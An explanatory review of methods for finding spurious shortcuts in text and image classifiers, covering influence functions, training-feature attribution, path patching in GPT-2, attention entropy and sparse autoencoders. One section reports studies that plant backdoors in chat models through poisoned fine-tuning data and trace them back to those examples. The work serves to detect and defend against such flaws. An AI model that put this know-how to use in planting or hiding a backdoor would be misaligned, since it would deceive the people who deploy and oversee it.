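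A planted shortcut could show which of these explanations is right. If a model's answer depends on one known token, keeping that token should preserve the answer, so a method that has to keep half of the text to do so has ranked the token too low. For a classifier built on a current language model, the dry run that Zhou and colleagues recommend is therefore a better guide than the rankings from BERT. The dry run should include several training runs and shortcuts of more than one token, because nearly every method passed the single-token test on the LSTM.

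## Tracing predictions back to training examples

A salience method can only score words in the text being classified. It can therefore reveal a made-up token, but not the rule "same words, therefore implied" in natural language inference. A classifier that follows this rule may wrongly decide that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so even a perfect salience method could only highlight all of them. The pattern is easier to see in the training data, where many pairs labelled as implied also repeat their words. Training-data attribution looks for such pairs by estimating which training examples most influenced a given prediction.

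### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses influence functions, a technique from statistics, to estimate how a prediction would change if one training example had been missing. Measuring this directly for every IMDB training review would take 25,000 training runs, but influence functions need only a single trained model.

Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss (the error measure) over $n$ examples, so the average gradient is zero. Giving one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by some amount $\delta$. The gradient must also be zero at the new minimum, which approximately requires

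$$H\delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient for a test text gives the change in the loss on that text:

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

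A positive value means the loss would rise without the training example, so the example supported the label. To explain a prediction that may be wrong, researchers calculate the test loss for the label the model chose.

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in which the training example pushes the weights. It is large when the model fits the example badly and almost zero when the model is confident and right. The test gradient determines which weight changes matter for this text.

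The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. In a logistic classifier with one weight per word, far more examples constrain the weight of a common word than that of a rare one. If one ignores how words occur together, a training review influences the prediction on another review about 50 times as much through a shared word found in 1% of reviews as through one found in half of them.

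Koh and Liang tested the method on a spurious correlation that they created in hospital records. The records covered 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children, three of whom had been readmitted within 30 days. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children. A logistic classifier trained on these records misclassified many children in the test set. Its coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients. For one misclassified child, however, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

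A cue that appears in many training texts is harder to trace this way. If Morgan Freeman's name appears alongside praise in 72 reviews, removing one leaves 71 from which the model can learn the same link. Each review may therefore have little influence on a prediction, even if the name decides it. Koh and Liang leave the effect of groups of examples as an open question.

The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang adjusted the Hessian to account for this and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in an image network. That network had 2,616 weights, compared with about 110 million in BERT.

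### Influential examples in sentiment and inference data

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested whether the approximation is good enough for BERT. They fine-tuned its last four layers on 10,000 sentences from SST-2 (sentiment) and, separately, on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI (natural language inference). They then removed the 10% of training examples that most supported a prediction and trained the model again. The model's confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6.0% on SST-2 and 11.6% on MNLI. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% on SST-2 and made almost no difference on MNLI. The scores are useful for finding influential groups of about 1,000 examples, but this test does not show that the ranking within a group is right.

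Han and colleagues also compared influence with gradient-times-input salience. They deleted one word from a test text and checked how many of the 0.1% most influential training examples remained in the top 0.1%.

| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest salience score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Middle score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Lowest score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

For sentiment, deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list most, as expected, but for inference the largest change came from deleting the word that supposedly counted most against the prediction. In both tasks, deleting a word from either end of the ranking changed the list more than deleting one from the middle. Han and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation disagree on inference, where highlighting single words is less useful. The results also fit the sign problem of gradient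 times input on BERT, which often puts an important token at the bottom of the ranking.

To measure the role of word overlap in a single prediction, Han and colleagues took each training pair's influence $I$ and the overlap between its two sentences, and fitted the curve

$$\text{overlap} \approx a + bI + cI^2.$$

A positive $c$ means that overlap is high both in the training pairs that most support the prediction and in those that most oppose it. The average $c$ was 0.0033 for test pairs from HANS, where the first sentence contains every word of the second, and 0.00065 for ordinary MNLI pairs. Adding "not" to the second sentence of HANS pairs lowered the value for overlap from 0.0031 to 0.0005 and raised the value for negation words from −0.0011 to 0.0003.

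However, $c$ was almost the same whether or not the model predicted entailment for a HANS pair. Han and colleagues infer that the model recognises the overlap in both cases. But the influential examples may just resemble the test pair, whatever rule the model applied. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it.

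### Cheaper substitutes

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing it for BERT would take about 12 petabytes. Processing one test sentence took about five minutes with an approximation limited to BERT's top five layers, and less than 0.01 seconds with only the last layer.

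Embedding similarity was faster still, at less than 0.0001 seconds. This method compares the lists of numbers that represent each text just before the classifier's final layer, and ranks training texts by how close they are to the test text. It needs no gradients or Hessian, but a similar text may not have influenced the prediction. In Koh and Liang's experiments with handwritten digits, for example, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful when the Hessian was left out, although many of them made the correct answer less likely.

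Similarity did about as well as influence functions on SST-2 but worse on MNLI. On SST-2, removing the 500 training examples most similar to a test sentence and retraining lowered the probability of the original prediction by 0.54, compared with 0.53 when influence functions chose the examples. On MNLI, the drop was 0.27 with similarity and 0.41 with influence functions.

For HANS pairs that the model wrongly judged as implied, the ten training pairs ranked highest by similarity had an average overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.44 for influence functions and 0.40 for randomly chosen pairs. Normalised influence reached 0.56. It uses the cosine of the angle between the training and test examples' gradients, after adjusting both for the Hessian, so a training example cannot rank highly just because its gradient is large. Without normalisation, badly fitted training examples tended to dominate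 the rankings for every test text.

Plain influence functions were therefore little better than chance at finding the cue that Han and colleagues had detected with them, possibly because this comparison used only the last layer and theirs used the last four. Han and colleagues also counted overlap among opposing examples, which a list of the ten highest scores leaves out.

### Training-feature attribution

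Even a good list of influential reviews leaves a developer to read hundreds of words and guess what the reviews have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined training-data attribution with salience in a method they call training-feature attribution:

1. Choose a set of validation texts, which may include difficult cases.
2. For each text, rank the training examples by influence or similarity.
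3. Score the tokens in the highest- and lowest-ranked training examples by how much a small change to each token would change that example's influence.
4. Combine the results over the validation texts and look for tokens that recur.
5. Edit the suspected cue in the validation texts and check whether the predictions change.

The third step takes the gradient of the influence with respect to a token's embedding in the training example. In the fourth step, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took the top and bottom 10% of training examples, kept each example's highest-scored token, and sorted these tokens by frequency. They also tried a discriminator, a logistic classifier that needs no token scores. It learns to tell the top 10% from the bottom 10% by their words, and its largest coefficients indicate possible cues. Either approach can reveal a word that the test text does not contain, which highlighting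 the test text cannot do.

They applied the method to the Davidson tweets after rewriting harmless tweets with features of African American English, for example by changing "the" to "da" and adding "yo". The rewriting changed 14.2% of predictions from harmless to toxic. Ordinary salience revealed "yo", "da" and "wit". Training-feature attribution missed these words but revealed exclamation marks and full stops. Reading whole influential tweets revealed neither the words nor the punctuation.

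Replacing exclamation marks and full stops with semicolons corrected 30% of the errors, which suggests that the classifier used punctuation. Replacing or deleting the dialect words corrected 84%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because these edits largely restored the original tweets. Retraining after removing "yo" and semicolons from the training data and replacing "da" and "wit" with standard spellings reduced the share of errors from 14.2% to 2.5%.

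### Detection rates for ratings and planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured how often each method found three known cues. In SST-2, they added "dragon" to positive sentences and "lizard" to negative ones, affecting 30% of the training set. They then counted how often the planted word ranked first. For IMDB reviews that quoted a rating, they counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens. For HANS, they checked whether the top token in an influential training pair appeared in both sentences of the pair.

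| Method | Planted word | Rating | Shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the test text | 12.1% | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test text | 13.5% | 78% | – |
| Similarity with gradient | 48.7% | 84% | 71.6% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 46.8% | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity with discriminator | 99.0% | 99% | – |
| Normalised influence with gradient | 50.6% | 98% | 37.9% |
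| Normalised influence with integrated gradients | 30.1% | 78% | 39.5% |
| Normalised influence with discriminator | 67.0% | 48% | – |

The best combination found a shared word far more often than random choice, which would find one in 16.7% of pairs. No combination was best on every cue. Normalised influence with the gradient found nearly all the ratings but was only moderately better than chance at finding shared words.

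Inverting the ratings lowered the probability of the predicted label in 85% of reviews but reversed only about a third of the predictions. A high detection rate for ratings therefore does not mean that the rating decided each prediction, because a list of five tokens does not distinguish a decisive cue from a minor one.

These rates are also hard to compare with those of counting methods such as pointwise mutual information, which produce one list for the whole training set. The methods in the table produced a separate list for each of 100 reviews, which the researchers chose because they contained a rating. A developer who did not already suspect ratings would have no reason to select those reviews. A fair comparison would use an ordinary validation set and one combined list for each method.

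The discriminator's 99% may also reflect the data more than the model. A trained classifier usually gives texts with the same label similar representations, so the texts most similar to a positive review will mostly be positive and the least similar mostly negative. A discriminator can then separate these groups by learning which words go with which label. It would give "dragon" a large coefficient even if the classifier ignored the word.

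The low scores for ordinary salience on the planted words are no more conclusive. Bastings and colleagues blame them on averaging the gradient's components, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues confirm that they averaged the components in order to keep the sign. But averaging explains the failure only in part. The criticism from Bastings and colleagues concerns this SST-2 test, not the one on ratings, and they did not publish a test of averaged integrated gradients.

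A method that ranked "dragon" and "lizard" low may also have been right. The planted words always agreed with the original label, so the classifier could learn the task from the rest of the text and give them little weight. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report checking whether the classifier used them. Word overlap is a stronger argument for tracing predictions to training data, because highlights on the test text cannot isolate that cue.

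### Language models with planted training data

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested training-data attribution on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of planted examples. In one experiment, the planted examples taught the models a backdoor, which worked in more than 99% of tests and never appeared in models trained on clean data. When the backdoor's trigger has caused a response, a good attribution method should rank the planted examples first.

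Li and colleagues tested six existing methods, all based on gradients with respect to the weights. For influence functions, only 1% to 5% of the ten highest-ranked training examples were planted, depending on the model. The best result among the six methods was 24%. Li and colleagues' own method reached 100% on all three models. It represents each example by combining the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the gradient for its state at the start of the response, then ranks training examples by their similarity to the test example.

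Li and colleagues argue that gradients over billions of weights are too noisy. But noise alone doesn't explain why LESS, one of the existing methods, did well when the planted examples were harmful requests and answers without a trigger. In that test, 90% to 98% of its ten top-ranked examples were planted. None of the six methods was a plain similarity search, so the comparison also doesn't show how much of the new method's success came from the gradient and how much from recognising prompts with the same trigger.

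The training data blamed for a prediction can therefore depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports a desired claim.

Retraining on altered data is a more direct check. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses it to study OLMo 2 7B, an open model that complied with harmful requests when distracting text followed them. Ranking the model's 378,341 preference pairs, each a preferred and a rejected answer, cost about $30 with a method based on internal representations, $320 with LESS and $500 with a language model as judge. The researchers then changed the data according to each ranking and retrained the model. Retraining can confirm that the highest-ranked pairs contributed to the behaviour, but it can't show how many pairs a method missed, because nobody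 planted the behaviour and there is no complete list of the pairs responsible.

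## Locating the shortcut inside the network

Eshuijs and colleagues traced how an actor's name in the middle of a review affects the label predicted at the end, which word scores and rankings of training examples do not show. They studied the GPT-2 classifiers they had trained on planted names, using methods from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the individual parts of a network do. If a few parts implement the shortcut, a developer may be able to switch them off without retraining the model.

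### Swapping one part at a time

GPT-2's two main kinds of component are attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to a later one, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running list of numbers at each position. In these experiments, the prompt offers the options "A" for negative and "B" for positive, and the model's answer depends on the list at the last position.

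Because that list is a sum, researchers can estimate how far a single component pushes the answer towards one label. Let $z$ be the component's output, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the weights that turn the final list into logits for the two labels. If one ignores a normalisation step, the component's logit difference is

$$LD(z) = z\cdot(w_A - w_B).$$

Here "A" stands for negative, so a positive value favours the negative label. The same formula applied to the whole list gives the model's overall preference.

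A high value does not prove that a component responds to the actor's name, because it could be responding to the prose. To separate the two, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, which compares two versions of a review that differ only in the name. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the review with the shortcut name and record the final logit difference.
2. Run it with a neutral name and store the output of every component.
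3. Run the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, and see how much the final logit difference changes.

Suppose the difference is 1.2 with the shortcut name and falls to 0.3 when one head's output comes from the neutral run. That head then accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 difference in favor of "negative". If replacing another head's output leaves the difference at 1.2, that head plays no direct part in the shortcut.

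The researcher also chooses which later components receive the replaced output. In the first round, the replaced output feeds only into the final answer, which identifies the components that directly affect the label. In the second round, it feeds only into those components, which identifies the earlier components that supply them with information.

The neutral name must have as many tokens as the shortcut name, so that every position in one run matches a position in the other. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore used random names of the right length and gender instead of the original actors' names. They ran the test on 200 positive reviews containing a name they had planted in negative ones.

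### The route from a name to a label

In the first round, head 11.2 had the largest effect, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. The first number is the layer, counted from 0 to 11, so all three are in the last two layers. Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and pushed the answer further towards a label when it did. No MLP layer had a significant direct effect.

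The second round showed that the label heads depend mainly on MLP layers, especially the first. The result was nearly the same whether the researchers patched the information that the heads copy or the information that determines where they attend. Earlier studies had found that MLP layers work like a store of associations and that early ones add facts about a named person to the name's representation. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the early layers enrich the name with learned associations, which the label heads then copy to the last position as evidence for a label. Their experiment did not identify which associations these layers add.

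To test how much of the shortcut this circuit explains, they ran the model on reviews with a neutral name and patched in the circuit's activity from a run with the planted name.

| True sentiment | Neutral name | Name planted in negative reviews | Neutral name, circuit patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The circuit reportedly reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest of the effect must come from outside the circuit.

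Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding before it has processed the whole review, but the early step may be only one contribution to the decision. In a decoder, the representation of a name contains nothing about the words that follow it, so the label the heads read there cannot reflect later praise or criticism. The heads act at the last position, though, near the end of the computation, where other components can still add evidence from the rest of the review. That evidence did count, since the model got 63.5% of positive reviews right despite the misleading name.

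The important heads also varied between models. With names at a frequency of 0.3%, head 11.2 was among the top three for Kristen Stewart, Nicolas Cage and Megan Fox. For Adam Sandler, the top three were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6. Early MLP layers and late heads were important in each case, but a developer could not use the head numbers from one model to decide which heads to switch off in another.

The number of components carrying the shortcut also depended on how often the name appeared in the training reviews. When many reviews contained it, a few components carried the shortcut, whereas with fewer reviews the effect was spread over more of them. At low frequencies, even the most important head hardly distinguished planted names from random ones. Most of the models with only two or seven planted reviews barely relied on the name, which may explain this result.

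### From heads to word scores

Eshuijs and colleagues turned the circuit into a salience method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose output at the last position has a logit difference above a threshold, ignoring the sign. The score of token $i$ is then

$$s_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot LD\!\left(x_i^{l-1}\,W^{l,h}_{VO}\right).$$

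$A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight from the last position $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The vector $x_i^{l-1}$ represents the token before that layer, and the matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ converts it into what the head would copy. The first factor therefore measures how much of the token's information the head moves, and the second measures how strongly that information favours one label.

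Unlike a plain attention weight, this score isn't high just because a head attends to a token. A comma whose information favours neither label scores zero, even if it gets 60% of a head's attention. A name with 30% of the attention and a logit difference of 2 scores 0.6.

This is the method that matched LIME at telling planted names from random ones. A developer also has to choose a cut-off above which a score counts as suspicious, which is easier if the two groups of scores are far apart. Eshuijs and colleagues measured this distance with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

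$$d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}.$$

The comparison favored head-based attribution, but the researchers designed that method after studying how GPT-2 processes planted names, then tested it on the same kind of name in the same kind of model. LIME had no such advantage. The new method may also save less computation than the paper's main text suggests, because the appendix gives 1,000 passes for LIME, not 3,000.

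The method was also applied to reviews without planted names. In one negative review that ends with "Rating: 4/10", it gave its highest score to the "10", while LIME scored "vampire" highest and integrated gradients scored "annoy" highest. The "10" outranks the "4" because the rating is complete only at that point. The method marks where label information becomes available, which may be slightly after the word responsible for it.

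The method could mislead a developer when the model processes a text properly. Information about a whole sentence may collect at its last token, such as a full stop. The method would then highlight the full stop, although the punctuation itself had no influence on the label. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that they studied only one kind of cue. It is unknown whether a writing style or a made-up pair of tokens follows the same route through a network.

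### Switching off the label heads

Removing the label heads' contribution greatly weakened the shortcut. The accuracies below match those of the model trained with Tom Hanks in positive reviews and Nicolas Cage in negative ones. The figures before removal were calculated from the published changes.

| Reviews | Original name | Hanks | Cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, before removal | 82.5% | 97.7% | 62.9% |
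| Positive, after | 82.2% | 89.4% | 81.4% |
| Negative, before removal | 72.5% | 31.6% | 88.7% |
| Negative, after | 73.1% | 61.8% | 74.8% |

Misleading names then lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, and accuracy with the original names barely changed. The model could therefore classify the prose without these heads.

The average combines uneven results. After the removal, Cage's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than 1 point, but Hanks's name still lowered it on negative reviews by 11. Eshuijs and colleagues found the heads by studying names like Cage's in positive reviews, so other heads may carry more of the effect in the opposite direction. They also warn that later heads can compensate for missing ones. Path patching needs a version of the review without the cue, so this method only finds heads for a cue that someone already suspects.

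### Attention entropy as a warning sign

Mateos Salles and colleagues propose a warning sign that does not require knowing the cue. If a model relies on a planted token, its attention should concentrate on that token. Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread. For tokens that receive shares $a_1, \dots, a_n$ of the attention, it is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \log_2 a_i.$$

Four tokens with equal shares have an entropy of 2 bits. If one gets 97% and the others get 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

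The researchers planted dates in half of the positive IMDB reviews and examined one attention head in Snowflake's 22-million-parameter model. They suggest investigating a dataset if one class's entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's. Their printed examples compare one positive review, with planted dates, to one negative review, using the same pair in all four settings.

| Planted dates | LoRA rank | Positive review, with dates | Negative review, without | Ratio |
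|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 6.63 | 7.58 | 87% |
| One | 64 | 7.05 | 7.62 | 92% |
| Many | 1 | 6.90 | 7.60 | 91% |
| Many | 64 | 7.21 | 7.65 | 94% |

All four ratios are below 95%, but the length of the reviews could explain much of the difference. If attention is perfectly even, the entropy of a text with $n$ tokens is $\log_2 n$. The positive review with one date in it has roughly 190 tokens, and the negative review has roughly 300. Even attention would therefore give entropies of about 7.6 and 8.2, a ratio of 92%, so the rule would flag this pair even if there were no shortcut.

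Mateos Salles and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the rule. Measuring it would require fine-tuning many models on clean data and counting how often one class's entropy falls below 95% of the other's by chance or because its reviews are shorter. Without that measurement, low entropy is at most a reason to examine a model more closely. The rule could also miss shortcuts when each class has its own planted token, as in the experiment with actors' names, because attention may become equally concentrated in both classes.

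### Sparse autoencoders

A path-patching result names a head or a layer but does not say what information it carries. The single numbers inside a network, called neurons, rarely help, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal representation $x$ as a sum of features that are easier to interpret:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

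Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$. The term $b$ is the same for every text, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to capture. Training the autoencoder makes this error small while penalising large total strengths, so that most strengths are zero on any given text. People can guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

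Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a gender cue from a classifier. They trained the classifier on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, including only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession both predicted the label perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender cue occurs naturally in the biographies, but the researchers planted its correlation with the label by choosing which biographies to include.

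Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Read examples of what activates each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data without them.

For the first step, they estimated how a feature's removal would change the classifier's error $m$. The simplest estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the gradient:

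$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

This is gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to an internal feature instead of a word. The researchers used a more accurate version that averages gradients over ten steps, like integrated gradients. It yielded 67 features, of which they judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.

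The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched each person's profession and gender on the balanced set. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on profession among the four combinations of profession and gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
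| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining came close to matching a classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data never separated gender from profession. Removing neurons was much less effective, even though the researchers used the balanced set to choose the 55 with the most influence on gender. They could not choose them by reading examples because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

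As Marks and colleagues say, SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the cue in advance. But they had built the gender cue into the data themselves, so they didn't judge the 67 features blind. Someone expecting no particular cue might have missed some of the 55, or removed useful features.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy to validate SHIFT, since much of the gender cue lies in individual words. The post reports that a classifier trained directly on embeddings of the biased data, with gender-related words deleted, scored 92.7% on balanced data, compared with 89% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. Those figures come from one run on a different language model from the one Marks and colleagues used, and the approach worked less well on their model family. Still, the result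 makes success on Bias in Bios weak evidence that SHIFT could remove a cue like formality, which no word list covers.

Later studies have kept using the task. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version in which a classifier trained to recognise the cue selects the features to remove. Training this classifier requires labels for the cue, so the automated version tests whether features can isolate a known cue, not whether a person would notice it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects features by fitting a sparse linear classifier to them. Its profession accuracy on Bias in Bios was about the same as SHIFT's or slightly higher, and it used fewer features and much less computation. This makes the method more practical for large models, but the objection to the task also applies to this study.

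### Comparison with simple probes

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so it matters whether a tool that needs less would find the same cues. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes built on autoencoder features across 113 classification datasets, mostly using Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary probes, such as logistic regression, used the raw representations. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

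The autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. They did no better overall when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognised mentions of a living room with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase. A feature described as a general concept can therefore be tied to particular words.

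Features exposed faults in datasets. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a single feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a difference that a classifier could exploit without learning anything about style. Another feature, which responded to strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78.

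A third case involved CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it contradicted the label looked ungrammatical. When three large language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in the original check, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the models.

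On the disputed sentences, the single feature matched the models' vote more often than the ordinary probe did. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate than the probe where the labels were not in dispute. The feature was useful for finding suspicious labels, but it was no better than the probe at classifying grammar overall.

Kantamneni and colleagues then found that ordinary probes could reveal the same faults. When they ran the logistic regression probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe for CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. Autoencoders may still have one advantage, because they split a classifier's evidence into separate features, whereas a probe of this kind gives a single score that may mix several cues. If a quoted rating and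 an actor's name both influence a sentiment label, separate features could in principle reveal both, while a single probe's strongest responses might show only the rating.

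## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named in advance

In a planted test, the experimenter already knows the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues knew to look for "zeroa" and "onea", so they could count how often a salience method ranked them first. A developer with a finished sentiment classifier doesn't know which words to look for. They have to pick texts that happen to contain the cue, examine the label it favours, and recognise it among highlighted words that may all look reasonable. Even with a method that passes the planted test, the developer can fail at any of these steps.

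### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with image classifiers. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis and identified dog breeds. The researchers added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital's initials, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

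To check that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class, and counted how many predictions switched. For a cue $c$ linked to class $j$, the score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The same check works for text. A developer could add "3/10" to reviews that a classifier labels positive and count how many it then labels negative.

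Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. The first kind, salience, scores the pixels of an image. They tested four salience methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at many points in the network). The second kind, concept activation, requires the user to collect images of a concept, such as a hospital tag. A linear classifier then finds the direction for that concept in the network's internal representation, and the method measures how much a step in that direction raises the score for a class. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on the model's prediction.

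For the salience methods, the researchers measured how similar two explanations looked on a scale where 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for bone age with the hospital tag.

| Explanations compared | Good result | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
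| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The second row, which measures false alarms, is the most worrying. The normal networks did not use the tag, but the methods still highlighted it almost as strongly as they did for the spurious networks. For dog breeds, the gradient map was closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the network relied on it.

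The third row represents a developer who has only images without the cue. The figures do not clearly support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the methods give no warning in this case. By their own scale, three of the four methods produced maps with only weak similarity, so the two networks' explanations did differ. But two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell whether 0.37 reflects the tag. A developer also usually has only one network, with nothing to compare it to.

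None of the four salience methods detected the background blur, even on images that contained it. Concept activation found the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. It raised fewer false alarms, but it did not distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones when the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist. Influence rankings responded to all three cues, including the blur. When the test image contained a cue, images with that cue became more common among the most influential ones. However, a developer would choose such a test image only if they already suspected the cue.

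The similarity figures do not carry over to text, where a word is a distinct unit that people can read. But the result still depends on the chosen input, since no salience method can highlight "Spielberg" in a review that does not mention him. Formality and word overlap are the nearest equivalents of the blur, because neither belongs to any particular word. The precision figures for planted words come from models that used the shortcut, so they show how often a method finds a cue that the model uses. False alarms in text, where a method highlights a cue that the model ignores, need to be measured separately.

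### Comparing explanations from many models

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. On a simple task with a striped cue, an ideal salience map scored 1.000 on the measure for known cues, and a map made of random noise scored 0.965. The measure also cannot compare a salience map with a list of training images, because each kind of explanation needs a different definition of similarity.

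They propose replacing the human reader with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model relies on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks from different starting weights. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each type. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on that test. A score of 50% means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations.

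The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average cross-entropy in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Here they are the explanations from spurious networks and those from normal ones. If the distributions are the same, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 and the loss is one bit, as for a coin toss. If they never overlap, the loss is 0. Real classifiers often fell too far short of the ideal for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

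They used two collections of computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | dSprites: square / stripe / noise | 3dshapes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% / 83.1% / 71.7% | 100% / 99.6% / 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% / 88.1% / 79.5% | 67.5% / 86.7% / 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% / 70.7% / 74.4% | 59.5% / 72.0% / 56.9% |

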